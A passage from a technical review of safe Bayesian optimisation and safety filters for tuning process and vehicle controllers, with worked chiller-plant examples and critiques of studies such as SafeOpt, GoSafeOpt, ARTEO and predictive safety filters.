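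*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains why a search needs both to expand the safe set and to look for the optimum. A search that only expands the set keeps measuring its border, and when the border can move no further, it continues reducing the uncertainty there before turning to the interior. A search that only looks for the optimum stops expanding the set once the best point no longer seems to lie near the border, even if a better one lies beyond it.

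*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, describes StageOpt, an algorithm that first expands the safe region and then optimises inside it. In a plant, this order would delay the savings, because the first stage tests setpoints near the limits whether or not they are cheap to run. StageOpt would therefore suit commissioning better than normal production.

### Tuning a controller on a flying machine

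The same search can tune a controller's gains, with each test being a run with one set of gains. Performance might be the average tracking error, and a constraint might limit the largest overshoot. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to several constraints for this use, because the gains that track best can also overshoot or require more than an actuator can deliver. A set of gains has to pass every constraint before the algorithm will try it.

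They tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft. In each run it had to move one metre sideways, and they scored the first five seconds. The algorithm could adjust two controller gains over a range that deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly. With β = 2, the algorithm ran 30 experiments. It started with small changes, then took larger steps to expand the safe region, and finally tested more finely around the best gains. No run fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller responded quickly and smoothly.

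The threshold in that experiment was a minimum level of performance, so falling below it would not necessarily have meant a crash. Thirty runs without a failure are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10% per run. A second experiment, with a more complex controller, gives better evidence that the safety rule mattered. The algorithm kept to safe settings when it used the rule, but without it the search covered a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe combination.

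Thirty runs would be practical for many process loops. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, where loops took 8 to 33 minutes to settle after a step, thirty runs would take 4 to 16.5 hours. But the quadrotor started every run from nearly the same position, whereas a plant's feed and load change between runs. An engineer would have to include these changes in the model or treat them as noise.

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) points out that, for a chosen β, the safe set also serves as a risk assessment of untried settings. An engineer could therefore review it before allowing any test.

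Hirt, Höhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning-Based Optimization of Model Predictive Control*, tune the objective of an MPC controller, instead of a few gains, for fast charging of lithium-ion batteries. Penalties that keep the controller away from its limits can make it too cautious, especially when its model is wrong. A safe Bayesian search adjusts the objective between charging runs, using the results of complete runs. In simulation, the tuned controller charged batteries faster than conventional MPC while meeting the safety constraints, even though its model did not match the simulated battery.

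### Weather, load and a plant that changes

The pressure margin at 22 °C is different on a mild night and a hot afternoon. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat such disturbances as contexts, inputs that the model takes into account but the controller cannot choose. They multiply two kernels:

k((x, z), (x′, z′)) = k_x(x, x′)·k_z(z, z′)

where x is the setpoint and z the context. A reading then says most about similar setpoints in similar weather.

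Suppose the chiller plant has one reading at 22 °C from a mild day, and the model gives the margins on mild and hot days a correlation of 0.8. The reading reduces the standard deviation of the margin from 20 kPa to 2 kPa for the mild day and 12 kPa for the hot day. If the predicted margin is 40 kPa for both days, the lower bounds, two standard deviations below it, are 36 and 16 kPa. With a required reserve of 30 kPa, 22 °C is allowed only on the mild day.

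The guarantee for this version holds only if every context that occurs has at least one certified setpoint. If a context has none, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm stop and ask an expert. A plant can seldom stop to wait for an answer, so it needs a default setpoint for weather it has not operated in, and that setpoint has to be safe in the worst case.

Contexts account for changes that a sensor can measure, but fouling often has no sensor. TVSafeOpt, which Li and colleagues present in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024), does more than let old readings fade. When it extends safety from one setpoint to another, it also subtracts an allowance for change over time:

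bound at x − L·|x − x′| − allowance for time ≥ 0

Suppose the lower bound at 23 °C is 56 kPa and L is 25 kPa per degree. Without drift, the lower bound at 22 °C is 31 kPa, just above the 30 kPa reserve, so the controller can certify that setpoint. Allowing 2 kPa for a week's fouling reduces the bound to 29 kPa, so the controller must measure again at 23 °C or stay there. How often it must test therefore depends on how quickly the plant can deteriorate.

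A safe set that shrinks can also become empty. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version avoids this by always keeping the seed, but fouling can make even the seed unsafe, and correcting a thermometer can reveal that it already was.

### Safe regions with a gap between them

SafeOpt can miss the best setpoint even if its model is excellent. If an unsafe region separates two safe ones, SafeOpt normally explores only the one that contains the safe seed. *BOATS* (2024) raises this problem in applying SafeOpt to thermoacoustic control (the control of heat-driven pressure oscillations). A larger seed helps only if someone already knows a safe point in the other region.

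*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) tests points outside the certified set, but monitors each test and interrupts it if necessary. It first explores locally, as SafeOpt does. During every safe run, it records the states the machine passes through and the controller settings in use. Since the rest of that run was safe, the same settings should also be safe if the machine reaches one of those states by another route, so each record provides a backup to switch to when a test is interrupted.

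After the local search, the algorithm picks the most uncertain settings outside the safe set and starts a run with them. At each measurement it looks for a stored state x_s close enough to the present state x that

bound for the backup − L·(|x − x_s| + Ξ) ≥ 0

where Ξ is the furthest the machine can move before the next measurement. If no stored state passes, it switches to the backup with the largest safety margin. If the run finishes without a switch, the new settings are safe, and local exploration starts again around them. The algorithm puts interrupted settings on a list and reconsiders them when it has more backups.

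In the chiller plant, suppose a backup has a lower bound of 40 kPa, L is 20 kPa per degree and the water can change by 0.5 °C between measurements. Then a test may continue as long as the water is within 1.5 °C of the backup's stored state.

Sukhija and colleagues first tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm, in 20 searches of 200 runs each. Two parameters determined how the arm moved to a target, and a grid search showed that their safe values lay in separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and hardly improved on the initial settings. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the grid search's best score. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's runs were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. The unsafe runs, about four in 4,000, all occurred during local exploration, which does not use the backups.

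In a second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path close to a wall, with four parameters to tune. GoSafeOpt again outperformed a version of SafeOpt, and neither made any unsafe tests. A method that merely discouraged unsafe tests performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 of them on average. Sukhija and colleagues also report that GoSafeOpt outperformed competing methods on a real arm with seven joints.

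The algorithm's assumptions are hard to meet in a process plant. It requires frequent measurements of the full state, a bound on how far the state can move between measurements, and the same starting state for every run (unless the starting state is treated as a context). Plants usually have no sensors for a column's internal compositions or the heat in a reactor's walls, so two moments with the same measurements may need different backups.

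GoSafeOpt can cross a gap between two safe sets of gains because the controller can change gains at once, without operating the machine at the values between them. Water temperature has to change gradually, so water going from 26 to 21 °C must pass through 23 °C. If some water temperatures between two good setpoints are themselves unsafe, the monitor should interrupt every attempt to cross. The method is therefore more promising for tuning controller gains, or for choices such as which pumps to run, than for choosing temperature setpoints.

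### Many setpoints at once

The basic form of SafeOpt compares every point on a grid. With 100 values for each setpoint, two setpoints give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* describes a version that replaces the grid with swarms of moving points, some searching for possible optima and others for places where the safe set could grow. Sukhija and colleagues compared their method against this version in the four-parameter task.

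Faster computation does not reduce the number of experiments, however. If a safe region is ten grid points wide in every direction, its border has 2 points with one setpoint, 36 with two and 488 with three. Testing all 488 for two hours each would take 41 days. The model makes most of these tests unnecessary, since each reading gives information about nearby points, but the border still grows quickly as setpoints are added. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation usually deals with few variables and suggest looking for a smaller number of combinations of variables that matter.

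Engineers can also use the structure of the plant. If total power is the sum of the power of five machines, five models with one input each need far less data than one model with five inputs. ARTEO, an algorithm for adaptive real-time exploration and optimisation, uses this structure.

### ARTEO: exploring while meeting production targets

A plant that has to deliver a certain amount of cooling cannot set aside a day for experiments at other loads. Korkmaz, Zagórowska and Mercangöz (2022), in *Safe and Adaptive Decision-Making for Optimization of Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore add exploration to the plant's normal optimisation. At each step ARTEO minimises

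C(x) − z·Σ σᵢ(x)

where C is the predicted cost of the decision x, including any missed target, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the model for machine i, and z is the price put on uncertainty. The weight z is normally zero. ARTEO raises it only when a rule permits exploration, for example when the target has not changed and the plant is already meeting it. At other times the controller still learns from whatever new operating points the changing targets require.

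The safety constraint always applies, including during exploration. The optimiser has to respect it for the unfavourable end of each machine's uncertainty interval. For two electric motors that together may produce at most 225.6 A, the condition is

μ₁ + βσ₁ + μ₂ + βσ₂ ≤ 225.6

If β is 2 and each σ is 5 A, this reserves 20 A. If the two errors were independent, about 14 A would be enough for the same β, so the condition is cautious as long as the intervals are right.

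ARTEO requires more engineering knowledge than SafeOpt. The formulas for cost and safety must be known except for the individual machine curves. The safety formula must also be monotonic in each curve, as when total current rises with any motor's current. The worst case then lies at one end of the interval. Like SafeOpt, ARTEO needs safe starting points and a GP bound that holds.

The motor study simulated two motors working as generators. ARTEO had to choose their torques, between 0 and 38 newton metres, so that the total current followed a changing target. It began with two safe points per motor and no other information about how torque affected current. It could explore when the target stayed the same and the last error was under 5 A. At its second step, it raised the torque on one motor and lowered it on the other, which gave it new readings from both while keeping the total current below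 the limit. It learned both motors' curves and did not exceed the current limit, even when the target was above it.

Korkmaz and colleagues also compared ARTEO with an optimistic search that had a safety check, using 50 simulations from different starting points. The optimistic search often broke the current limit in its first steps and tracked the target less closely than ARTEO. But the setup gave ARTEO an advantage, because the other method had to learn the cost and the safety function without their formulas. The results therefore show the value of building known structure into the problem at least as much as the value of ARTEO's exploration rule.

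Of the five values tried for the weight z in this simulation, 25 worked best, and a separate search gave 28. Korkmaz and colleagues found these values by repeating the whole simulation, which is impossible on a plant. For a plant, they suggest starting with an arbitrary value and adjusting it by replaying the collected data as more come in.

### The refrigeration plant

The refrigeration study mentioned earlier applied ARTEO to a simulated fish-freezing plant where five screw compressors shared the load. The smallest could provide 56 to 220 kW of cooling, the medium one 237 to 537 kW, and the three large ones 194 to 795 kW each. Given three safe readings from each compressor, ARTEO had to divide the cooling demand among the five without using more than 1,580 kW of electricity, about 80% of the maximum.

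Many combinations of compressor loads produce the same total cooling, so the controller can try new loads without changing how much cooling the freezer receives. For example, if one compressor provides 50 kW more and another 50 kW less, the controller gets readings at two new loads. Korkmaz and colleagues allowed this kind of exploration when demand had been steady for two sampling instants and the plant could meet it to within 10 kW.

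Over a simulated Saturday, Sunday and Monday in the fishing season, ARTEO met demand except when the power cap or the compressors' minimum loads made this impossible. Its power use was close to that of an optimiser given the exact curves. Demand changed gradually enough for the controller to learn about moderate loads before it needed high ones.

This gradual change was necessary for safety. At the start, some of the true power curves lay outside the model's intervals at high loads, so the GP bound was already false there. The breach of the power cap described earlier happened when Korkmaz and colleagues brought the high demand forward. They suggest keeping each new operating point within a fixed distance of those already explored, which limits the step size to protect against an overconfident model. With this limit, the plant sometimes could not meet a sudden demand, so the operator would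 have to decide in advance whether production or the cap comes first.

They also propose raising z when prediction errors grow, as they would if a compressor deteriorated. Discarding old readings would have a similar effect, because the model would become less certain and the same z would give exploration more weight. Both changes lead to more tests, but only discarding readings makes the safety check stricter.

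### Letting feedback loops hold the constraints

All these methods need a model of every safety constraint. Krishnamoorthy's method, ECCBO, doesn't need one for constraints that a sensor can measure and a feedback loop can control. For example, it uses a separate controller for the pressure margin and searches over that controller's setpoint, instead of searching over fan speeds or water temperatures and predicting the margin.

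In the chiller plant, a PI controller could adjust the tower fans to hold the margin at a chosen value. The Bayesian search would try margins of 100, 60 or 40 kPa and record the power once the plant had settled. With a 30 kPa reserve, the software would reject any setpoint below 30 kPa. The best setpoint is 40 kPa, which corresponds to a water temperature of 22 °C, but neither the search nor the engineer needs this relation. If fouling changes it, the loop will settle at a different water temperature and still hold the requested margin.

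For each constraint, an engineer chooses a manipulated variable that affects it strongly and quickly, preferably one with plenty of room to move. The search also sets any leftover manipulated variables. If there are more constraints than manipulated variables, selectors like those Skogestad describes can determine which controller has priority.

Krishnamoorthy proves that the total violation at steady state is zero for any search rule, provided that every loop eventually reaches its setpoint. This follows almost directly from the fact that the search can choose only permitted setpoints. The proof assumes nothing about the GP. Errors in the GP can make the search slow or expensive, but they cannot make it choose an unsafe steady state. Where suitable loops are available, this seems a better basis for safety than a norm that nobody can measure.

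He tested the method on a simulated Williams-Otto reactor, a standard problem in which two raw materials react to form useful products and a by-product. The outlet was allowed to contain at most 8% by-product and 12% of one raw material by mass. One PI loop controlled the by-product through the reactor temperature, and another controlled that raw material through the feed rate of the other raw material. The search chose setpoints between 7% and 8% for the by-product and between 7% and 12% for the raw material.

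After ten simulated hours, the feed of the first raw material rose from 1 to 1.9 kg/s. This moved the optimum to the 12% limit, and the search found it without ever requesting more than 12%. When the feed returned to 1 kg/s at 25 hours, the search went back to the earlier optimum in one step because its model already included readings at that feed rate. In previous work on the same reactor, an ordinary constrained Bayesian search often requested setpoints far beyond the limits. Safe Bayesian optimisation avoided such setpoints but needed a well-calibrated model for each constraint.

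The plant still briefly violated the raw-material limit when the feed changed at ten hours, because the loop needed time to respond. The proof covers only settled operation, but the plant can trip long before it settles. A request for 40 kPa would take the chiller below its 30 kPa reserve if the loop overshot by more than 10 kPa. An engineer can raise the lowest permitted request, limit how quickly the setpoint moves, or add a filter that checks the plant's predicted path.

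A loop can also fail to reach its setpoint if the fans are already at full or minimum speed, and a biased pressure sensor would make the controller hold the wrong margin. Some constraints have no continuous measurement, such as a product property that a laboratory reports once a shift. For those, the search still needs a model and an allowance for the model's error.

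## Filtering unsafe actions while the plant is moving

A setpoint that is safe once the plant has settled can still cause a trip while the plant is moving toward it. In the invented chiller plant, a single step from 26 to 22 °C with the 20% overshoot considered earlier would briefly cut the margin to 24 kPa, below the owner's 30 kPa reserve. Four steps of 1 °C, with time to settle after each, reach the same setpoint without taking the water below 21.8 °C, where the margin is 36 kPa.

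A safety filter sits between the learning controller and the plant and checks every proposed action. It passes safe actions on and replaces each unsafe one with a safe action, usually the one closest to what the controller proposed. To do this, the filter needs a description of the states from which the plant can still stay within its limits.

### Invariant sets

Suppose a temperature T must not exceed 27 °C and is rising by r °C a minute. The controller can't change the temperature directly. It can only change r, by an amount a of at most 0.1 in either direction each minute:

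T⁺ = T + r

r⁺ = r + a

At T = 26.5 °C and r = 0.3, the plant is within its limit. But even if the controller slows the rise as much as it can, the temperature climbs by another 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 °C to 27.1 °C, which is over the limit. The controller can keep the temperature within the limit only if it starts slowing the rise at or below 26.4 °C when r = 0.3, 26.7 °C when r = 0.2, and 26.9 °C when r = 0.1.

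A control-invariant set is a set of states in which the controller always has a permitted action that keeps the plant inside the set. The states from which the controller can stop in time form such a set, but the set of all states below 27 °C is not control-invariant, because some of them lead to a violation whatever the controller does. SafeOpt's safe set is a list of setpoints or controller gains, so it does not indicate whether the plant is already moving too fast.

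### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The largest invariant set is easy to find with two variables but very hard with dozens, so engineers often settle for a smaller set that they can describe with one function.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else. If the controller keeps V from rising, a plant that starts in the region where V ≤ α stays there, so that region is invariant. For the heated tank, V could be x², the squared deviation from the setpoint. With a gain of 0.4, each step shrinks the deviation to 0.7 of its size and V to 0.49 of its value, so any band around the setpoint is invariant. With a gain of 4, V grows by 21% a step, so it cannot be used to show that any band is invariant.

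With several variables, the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets the weights on the variables' squares and pairwise products. The region where V ≤ α is then an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Limits on separate variables form a box, and an ellipse inside a box misses the corners. In two dimensions it covers at most 79% of the box, and in six dimensions at most 8%. A filter based on such a function can therefore forbid many safe states.

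A control barrier function h measures the margin instead. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on the boundary, and the filter requires

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

with γ between 0 and 1. The margin may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ in one step. Far from the boundary this allows large moves in any direction, while close to it the plant has to slow down. The condition suits exploration better than a Lyapunov condition does, because it doesn't keep pulling the plant back to one setpoint.

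### One filtered step

Suppose the temperature is 26 °C, the limit is 27 °C and γ is 20%. In this plant the action v affects the temperature at once:

T⁺ = 26 + 0.1v ± 0.05

where ±0.05 °C is the model's error bound. The learning controller proposes v = 3. The margin is 1 °C and may shrink to no less than 0.8 °C, so the next temperature must not exceed 26.2 °C. In the worst case,

26 + 0.1v + 0.05 ≤ 26.2

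which gives v ≤ 1.5. The filter cuts the action from 3 to 1.5.

The original action would have taken the temperature to at most 26.35 °C, well below the limit. The filter rejects this action because the rule also restricts how quickly the plant may approach the limit. The rule alone would have allowed v = 2, and the allowance for model error reduces this by 0.5.

The largest permitted action shrinks with the margin. It reaches zero at 26.75 °C, and above that the controller has to cool. The controller therefore cannot deliberately hold the plant between 26.75 and 27 °C while exploring, even if the cheapest operating point is there. If new data halve the model's error to 0.025 °C, the controller can hold temperatures up to 26.875 °C with the same limit and rule.

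The guarantee holds only if the model's real error stays within the assumed bound. If the real error is 0.1 °C upward at every step and the learning controller always takes the largest action allowed, the temperature passes 27 °C on the eighth step. A controller that refits its model also has to record the action the filter sent. In the first step, v = 1.5 raises the temperature by about 0.15 °C. If the log contains the proposed 3 instead, the refitted model will underestimate the effect of v by half, and the filter will allow actions that are too large.

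For the plant that needs time to brake, 27 − T doesn't work as a barrier function. The next temperature is T + r whatever the controller does now, so the filter can't enforce the rule by changing a. A working function also has to subtract the temperature rise that will occur during braking. For plants with many interacting variables, finding a function that works everywhere can be harder than solving the control problem itself.

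### Keeping a way back

A predictive safety filter avoids having to find such a function for the whole operating range. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, check each proposed action by searching for a backup plan. With a planning horizon of N steps, the filter minimises

‖u₀ − u_L‖

over the sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, where u_L is the learning controller's proposal. The model must predict that every action and state in the plan respects the limits and that the plan ends in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe for ever. If such a plan exists with u₀ = u_L, the proposal passes unchanged.

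In the braking example, the terminal safe set could be every state with r = 0 and T no higher than 27 °C, since a = 0 keeps the temperature there. Suppose T is 26.3 °C, r is 0.2 and the learning controller proposes a = 0.1. That action would bring T to 26.5 °C and r to 0.3, and the temperature would then reach 27.1 °C even with full braking. The filter therefore cuts a to 0.067. From 26.5 °C, the temperature can then rise by 0.267, 0.167 and 0.067 °C and stop at 27 °C.

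The plan has four steps, including the proposed one. If the horizon were only two steps, the filter would have to apply full braking immediately, because no other two-step plan brings r to zero. It would do the same at 20 °C, where there is no danger. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set reduces this caution. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, notes that the plan may also end in states that the plant has previously visited safely. For a chiller plant, this could mean returning to yesterday's setpoint if today's weather and load are no worse.

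The filter applies only the first action of its plan and then searches again. If the new search fails, the filter follows the rest of the last successful plan, and then the terminal controller takes over. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the terminal set must be invariant for the search to keep succeeding. Without that requirement, a plan could stay within the limit at each checked step but end at 26.9 °C with the temperature still rising by 0.3 °C a minute.

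Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety requirement covers the whole run, not each moment separately:

Pr(all states and actions stay within limits at every step) ≥ p

They illustrate the filter on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up without overshooting the upright position. The initial data come only from around the bottom of the swing.

### Plans that spread out

A model that is slightly wrong at each step can be very wrong at the end of a plan. Suppose the heated tank's model makes an error of up to 0.1 °C per step. If the heater follows a plan fixed in advance, the errors can add up to

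0.1·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 °C

because 90% of each deviation remains after a step. If temperatures may be at most 2 °C above normal, the plan itself has to stay below 1 °C.

Tube-based MPC reduces this spread by assuming that feedback will correct deviations from the plan. With a gain of 0.4, 70% of a deviation remains after each step, and the accumulated deviation is at most 0.33 °C. The plan can then go up to 1.67 °C, but it has to leave 0.13 heater units free for the corrections.

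In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024), Gronauer, Haider and colleagues calculate such tubes with several neural networks. They first train the networks on data from a safe but poorly performing controller. The method rejects a plan if even one network's tube leaves the limits or ends outside the terminal set. In simulations, it caused far fewer violations than other reinforcement learning methods, but it eliminated them only when the team added a rough physical model.

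The safety argument assumes that the tubes contain the plant's real path. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, since the networks can be accurate only where they have data. The networks can also all make the same mistake, as in any ensemble.

### The ABB and KTH simulations

Tonini and colleagues, who work at the industrial automation company ABB and at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, combined a Lyapunov function with a model that improves during operation. Their study of May 2026 used only simulations. The model adds a Gaussian process's correction μ, with standard deviation σ, to an engineer's linear model, Ax + Bu. At each step the filter chooses the action u and a slack variable s ≥ 0 that minimise

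‖u − u_lin‖² + ρs

subject to the limits on u and to

∇V·(Ax + Bu + μ) + βσ‖∇V‖ + λV ≤ s

where u_lin is the action of a controller that stabilises the linear model and ∇V contains the slopes of V. The first term in the condition is the predicted rate of change of V. The second is the most that the model's error could add to it, and the third sets how fast V has to fall. As σ shrinks, more states satisfy the condition with s = 0 and the certified set grows.

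In one test with two state variables, no run violated a limit. Over 12 rounds, the training data grew from 100 to 3,400 points, and the certified set grew by 27.7%, from 3,993 to 5,098 grid points. Almost all of the certified set's growth came in the fourth round, when the model's typical error fell from 1.11 to 0.23.

The other test used three connected water tanks, with an adjustable outlet valve on each and an unsteady inflow to the middle one. The levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the filter, the level in the third tank fell to 44.8%. With it, all levels stayed within these limits in five rounds lasting about 2,000 seconds.

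This is a mild test of the filter. The third tank's target was 45.2% at the time, so the level undershot its target by 0.4 percentage points and crossed the limit by only 0.2. Keeping every target at least half a percentage point inside the band would probably have prevented the violation too.

The intervals behind the certificates are a more serious concern. The 34% coverage of nominal 95% intervals mentioned earlier came from a separate comparison on the two-variable system, using the squared-exponential kernel. A rougher kernel, Matérn 3/2, covered only 27% there. Yet Matérn 3/2 covered at least 99.9% of the points for every tank, while the squared-exponential kernel covered 54% for the second tank. An engineer therefore can't rely on one kernel for every plant.

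During the first three rounds of the two-variable test, coverage was 37%. The safety theorem assumes valid error bounds, so it gives little support to the sets certified in those rounds. No violations occurred, which is evidence that the runs were safe but does not show that the certificates were reliable.

### What the slack variable does to the guarantee

The slack variable s ensures that the filter can always return an action. If no action makes V fall fast enough in the worst case, s rises above zero and relaxes the condition. But the theorem covers only states where the condition can hold with s = 0, so the guarantee does not apply at any step where the filter uses slack.

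If the penalty ρ is too small, the filter can use slack even when a safe action exists. In the earlier temperature example, the filter with slack minimises (v − 3)² + ρs subject to v ≤ 1.5 + s. With ρ = 1, it chooses v = 2.5 and s = 1, although v = 1.5 needs no slack. The margin could then shrink by 30% instead of 20%. With ρ = 3 or more, the filter chooses v = 1.5. Tonini and colleagues recommend a large ρ for this reason, but the size needed depends on the plant and the proposed actions.

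A positive s is not always dangerous, because V still falls as long as s is smaller than λV, only more slowly than required. The version for sampled control adds an allowance for the time between samples, so the filter needs slack even at the setpoint, where V is already zero and can't fall. An engineer should therefore record s and compare it with λV. If s is larger, the plant may be moving outward, and a backup controller should take over.

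Satisfying the condition at one step also does not guarantee lasting safety. When V falls, the plant stays inside its current ellipse, but it could move to a part of that ellipse where the model is so uncertain that no action satisfies the condition without slack. The certificate should therefore cover a whole ellipse in which every state has a permitted action, not just a collection of individually acceptable states.

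### Why the information term has no effect

Tonini and colleagues describe their controller as maximising information gain. In one version of the objective, they subtract α·wᵀσ(x), which should reward the controller for going where the model is uncertain. To keep the problem easy to solve, they evaluate σ at the current state and hold it constant during the step.

The term then cannot affect which action is chosen, because it lowers every action's cost by the same amount. Suppose two actions have costs of 4 and 1, and the term for present uncertainty is 5. Subtracting 5 gives −1 and −4, so the second action still has the lower cost. For the same reason, information did not affect the choice of action in Tan and colleagues' version without active learning. The term is also missing from the algorithm that Tonini and colleagues list.

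The simulations did explore, because a separate rule chose new target states partly for their uncertainty. The filter then kept the plant within limits on the way to each target. For the filter itself to select informative actions, it would need σ at the predicted next state, which depends on u. Since σ is nonlinear, the filter's optimization problem would no longer be a simple quadratic program.

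### When no permitted action exists

Without slack, there may be no permitted action that satisfies the filter's rule. In the one-step example at 26.8 °C, the margin is 0.2 °C and the rule requires v ≤ −0.1, which is impossible if the equipment can heat but not cool. A larger disturbance than expected could put the plant in such a state, and correcting a thermometer could show that it is already in one.

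Following the previous backup plan helps if the search failed because of a small change or a numerical problem, but it is less reliable if the plant has moved away from the path the plan predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that minor departures from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it can relax the limits on the state, and prove that it brings the plant back towards the states where the original filter works.

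Their slack therefore has its own guarantee, unlike the slack in Tonini and colleagues' filter. In the braking example at 26.5 °C and r = 0.3, the second problem would find the plan with the smallest violation still possible, which peaks at 27.1 °C. That is useful if 27 °C is a limit on product quality, but if equipment trips at 27 °C, recovery comes too late. In that case, the engineer should set the filter's limit far enough below the trip to leave room for recovery.

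### A heat pump on a vehicle test bench

A simpler safeguard, which limits the size of each setpoint change, has been tested on hardware. *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) develops it for the heat pump that cools an electric car's cabin.

The setpoint is the subcooling, which is how many degrees the liquid refrigerant is below its condensing temperature. More subcooling increases the cooling effect but makes the compressor work harder, so efficiency peaks at an intermediate value. More subcooling also raises the compressor's discharge pressure, which must stay below a limit.

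The search starts from a setpoint that engineers know to be safe and tries one slightly higher and one slightly lower. These tests show which direction brings the pressure closer to its limit. A Gaussian process then predicts the efficiency at other setpoints, and the controller picks an uncertain one that could plausibly be better. If it lies beyond the tested range on the side of the limit, the controller moves outward only by

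ε/B

where ε is a constant and B is a reciprocal barrier function, which grows as the pressure approaches its limit. The steps therefore become smaller near the limit, and the search stops when B reaches a chosen maximum.

A simple version for the chiller plant would set B = 1/m, where m is the pressure margin, and ε = 0.01. The first step from 26 °C would be 1.2 °C and would use 24 kPa, or 20% of the margin. Each later step would use 20% of the remaining margin, as with the barrier rule. But if the margin actually fell by 100 kPa per degree, the first step would use all of it. Choosing ε safely therefore requires some knowledge of the slope. Garg and colleagues tuned theirs, and warn that too large a value can cause a violation.

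In simulation, the method needed 18 experiments and 1.5 hours. A random search needed 25 experiments and a search driven only by uncertainty needed 22, and both broke the pressure limit. Those two searches could choose any subcooling from 3 to 40 K, although everything above 25 K was unsafe. The comparison shows that accounting for the limit helps, but not whether the method is better than SafeOpt or another safe search.

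The team then tested it on a car in a climate chamber (*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, 2026). The existing controller took its setpoints from a table that engineers had calibrated by hand.

| Outside air | Pressure limit (kPa) | Subcooling at optimum (K) | Subcooling found (K) | Experiments | Efficiency error, new method | Efficiency error, table |
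|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 1,900 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 7 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 2,100 | 14.4 | 15.3 | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 40 °C, 30% humidity | 2,300 | 16.0 | 15.15 | 7 | 1.3% | 0.44% |

The new method came within 2% of the best efficiency in all three cases and kept the pressure within the limit. But the search started at 15 K, which was already close to every optimum, and in the second case it finished slightly further from the optimum than it began. In the third case, the table was more efficient than the new method. The method can therefore search on real hardware without losing much efficiency, but it is unclear how well it would do from a poor starting point.

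The protection against high pressure also had little effect. In the first two cases, the highest setpoints tried were 18 and 18.7 K, below the 21.2 and 25.3 K at which the pressure would have reached its limit. The software calculated B from readings averaged after the system had settled, so it did not check the pressure peak during each change. The vehicle's existing safety software handled two other limits, on compressor temperature and on the state of the refrigerant entering the compressor.

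Garg and colleagues estimate that the method cuts calibration time by 69%, mainly because engineers no longer have to build and adjust a detailed model. The saving is plausible, but the test relied on an earlier sweep of the subcooling from 3 to 30 K. The team used that sweep both to find the true optimum and to set the Gaussian process's parameters. Someone calibrating a new vehicle wouldn't have this data without running a similar sweep, and the team's sweep exceeded the test's pressure limits.

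### Learning only what near-optimal control needs

A filter can keep a plant safe and still prevent it from improving. Suppose a learning controller repeatedly proposes 21 °C for the chiller water and the filter changes it to 23 °C each time. The plant produces more readings at 23 °C, but few that would help certify colder setpoints as safe. Prajapat and colleagues point out that a learning method usually loses its performance guarantees when a safety filter is added.

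Their own method, published in September 2025, plans for safety and learning together. It keeps a set of all the dynamic models that fit the data. Each plan must respect the limits and end in a known safe set under all of those models. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state where the model's uncertainty is above a threshold.

The controller may never reach that state, because the real plant may follow a different model. Prajapat and colleagues show that the controller learns something either way. If the plant follows the predicted path, the controller gets the planned reading. If the plant departs from the path by more than small errors and noise could explain, at least one reading along the way must come from a point where the model was uncertain. In the heated tank, the controller might plan to reach an untested 2 °C above normal because one model predicts that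 the heater is strong. If the temperature rises by only 1 °C, the controller learns that the heater is weaker.

After an informative reading, the controller updates the models and plans again from the plant's current state. It always has a safe route back to the known safe set but doesn't have to take it. This matters for a plant that can't return to the same starting state after every experiment.

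The stopping rule described earlier ends exploration once better knowledge could improve performance only slightly, which avoids wasting time on safe conditions that no good controller would use. The bound on the number of rounds at least quadruples when the required tolerance halves. It can also grow exponentially with the planning horizon if small deviations grow from step to step.

Prajapat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone, with ten random seeds for each. Its cumulative regret was about a tenth that of two other controllers, one that explored first and optimised later and one that never updated its model. Both tasks involved following a path, and the vehicles had only four and six state variables, while a distillation column can have far more.

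The guarantee also requires an initial safe set that is invariant under every plausible model, a controller that can move the plant anywhere within that set, and a model that is already accurate there. A working plant's normal operation might provide the set, but its records may not provide a model that is accurate within it. The guarantee requires a limit on noise too, and if the engineer sets it high enough to include rare disturbances, the plans will usually be too cautious.

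### Computing the answer in time

Schoellig and colleagues compare filters by how they represent the safe set and how much they compute. Reachability analysis computes in advance which states can lead to a violation. A barrier filter checks only the next step, often by solving a small quadratic program. A predictive filter optimises a plan at every interval. For a nonlinear plant, this problem is usually nonconvex, so the solver may find a poor plan or miss a safe one.

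Process plants allow more time for these calculations than drones do. Prajapat and colleagues' controller took about 32 milliseconds per calculation in the car simulation, while the loops in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant update once a minute. The model can be a bigger obstacle than the optimisation. In the three-tank study, the exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query with 200 data points, but the controller had to act every second.

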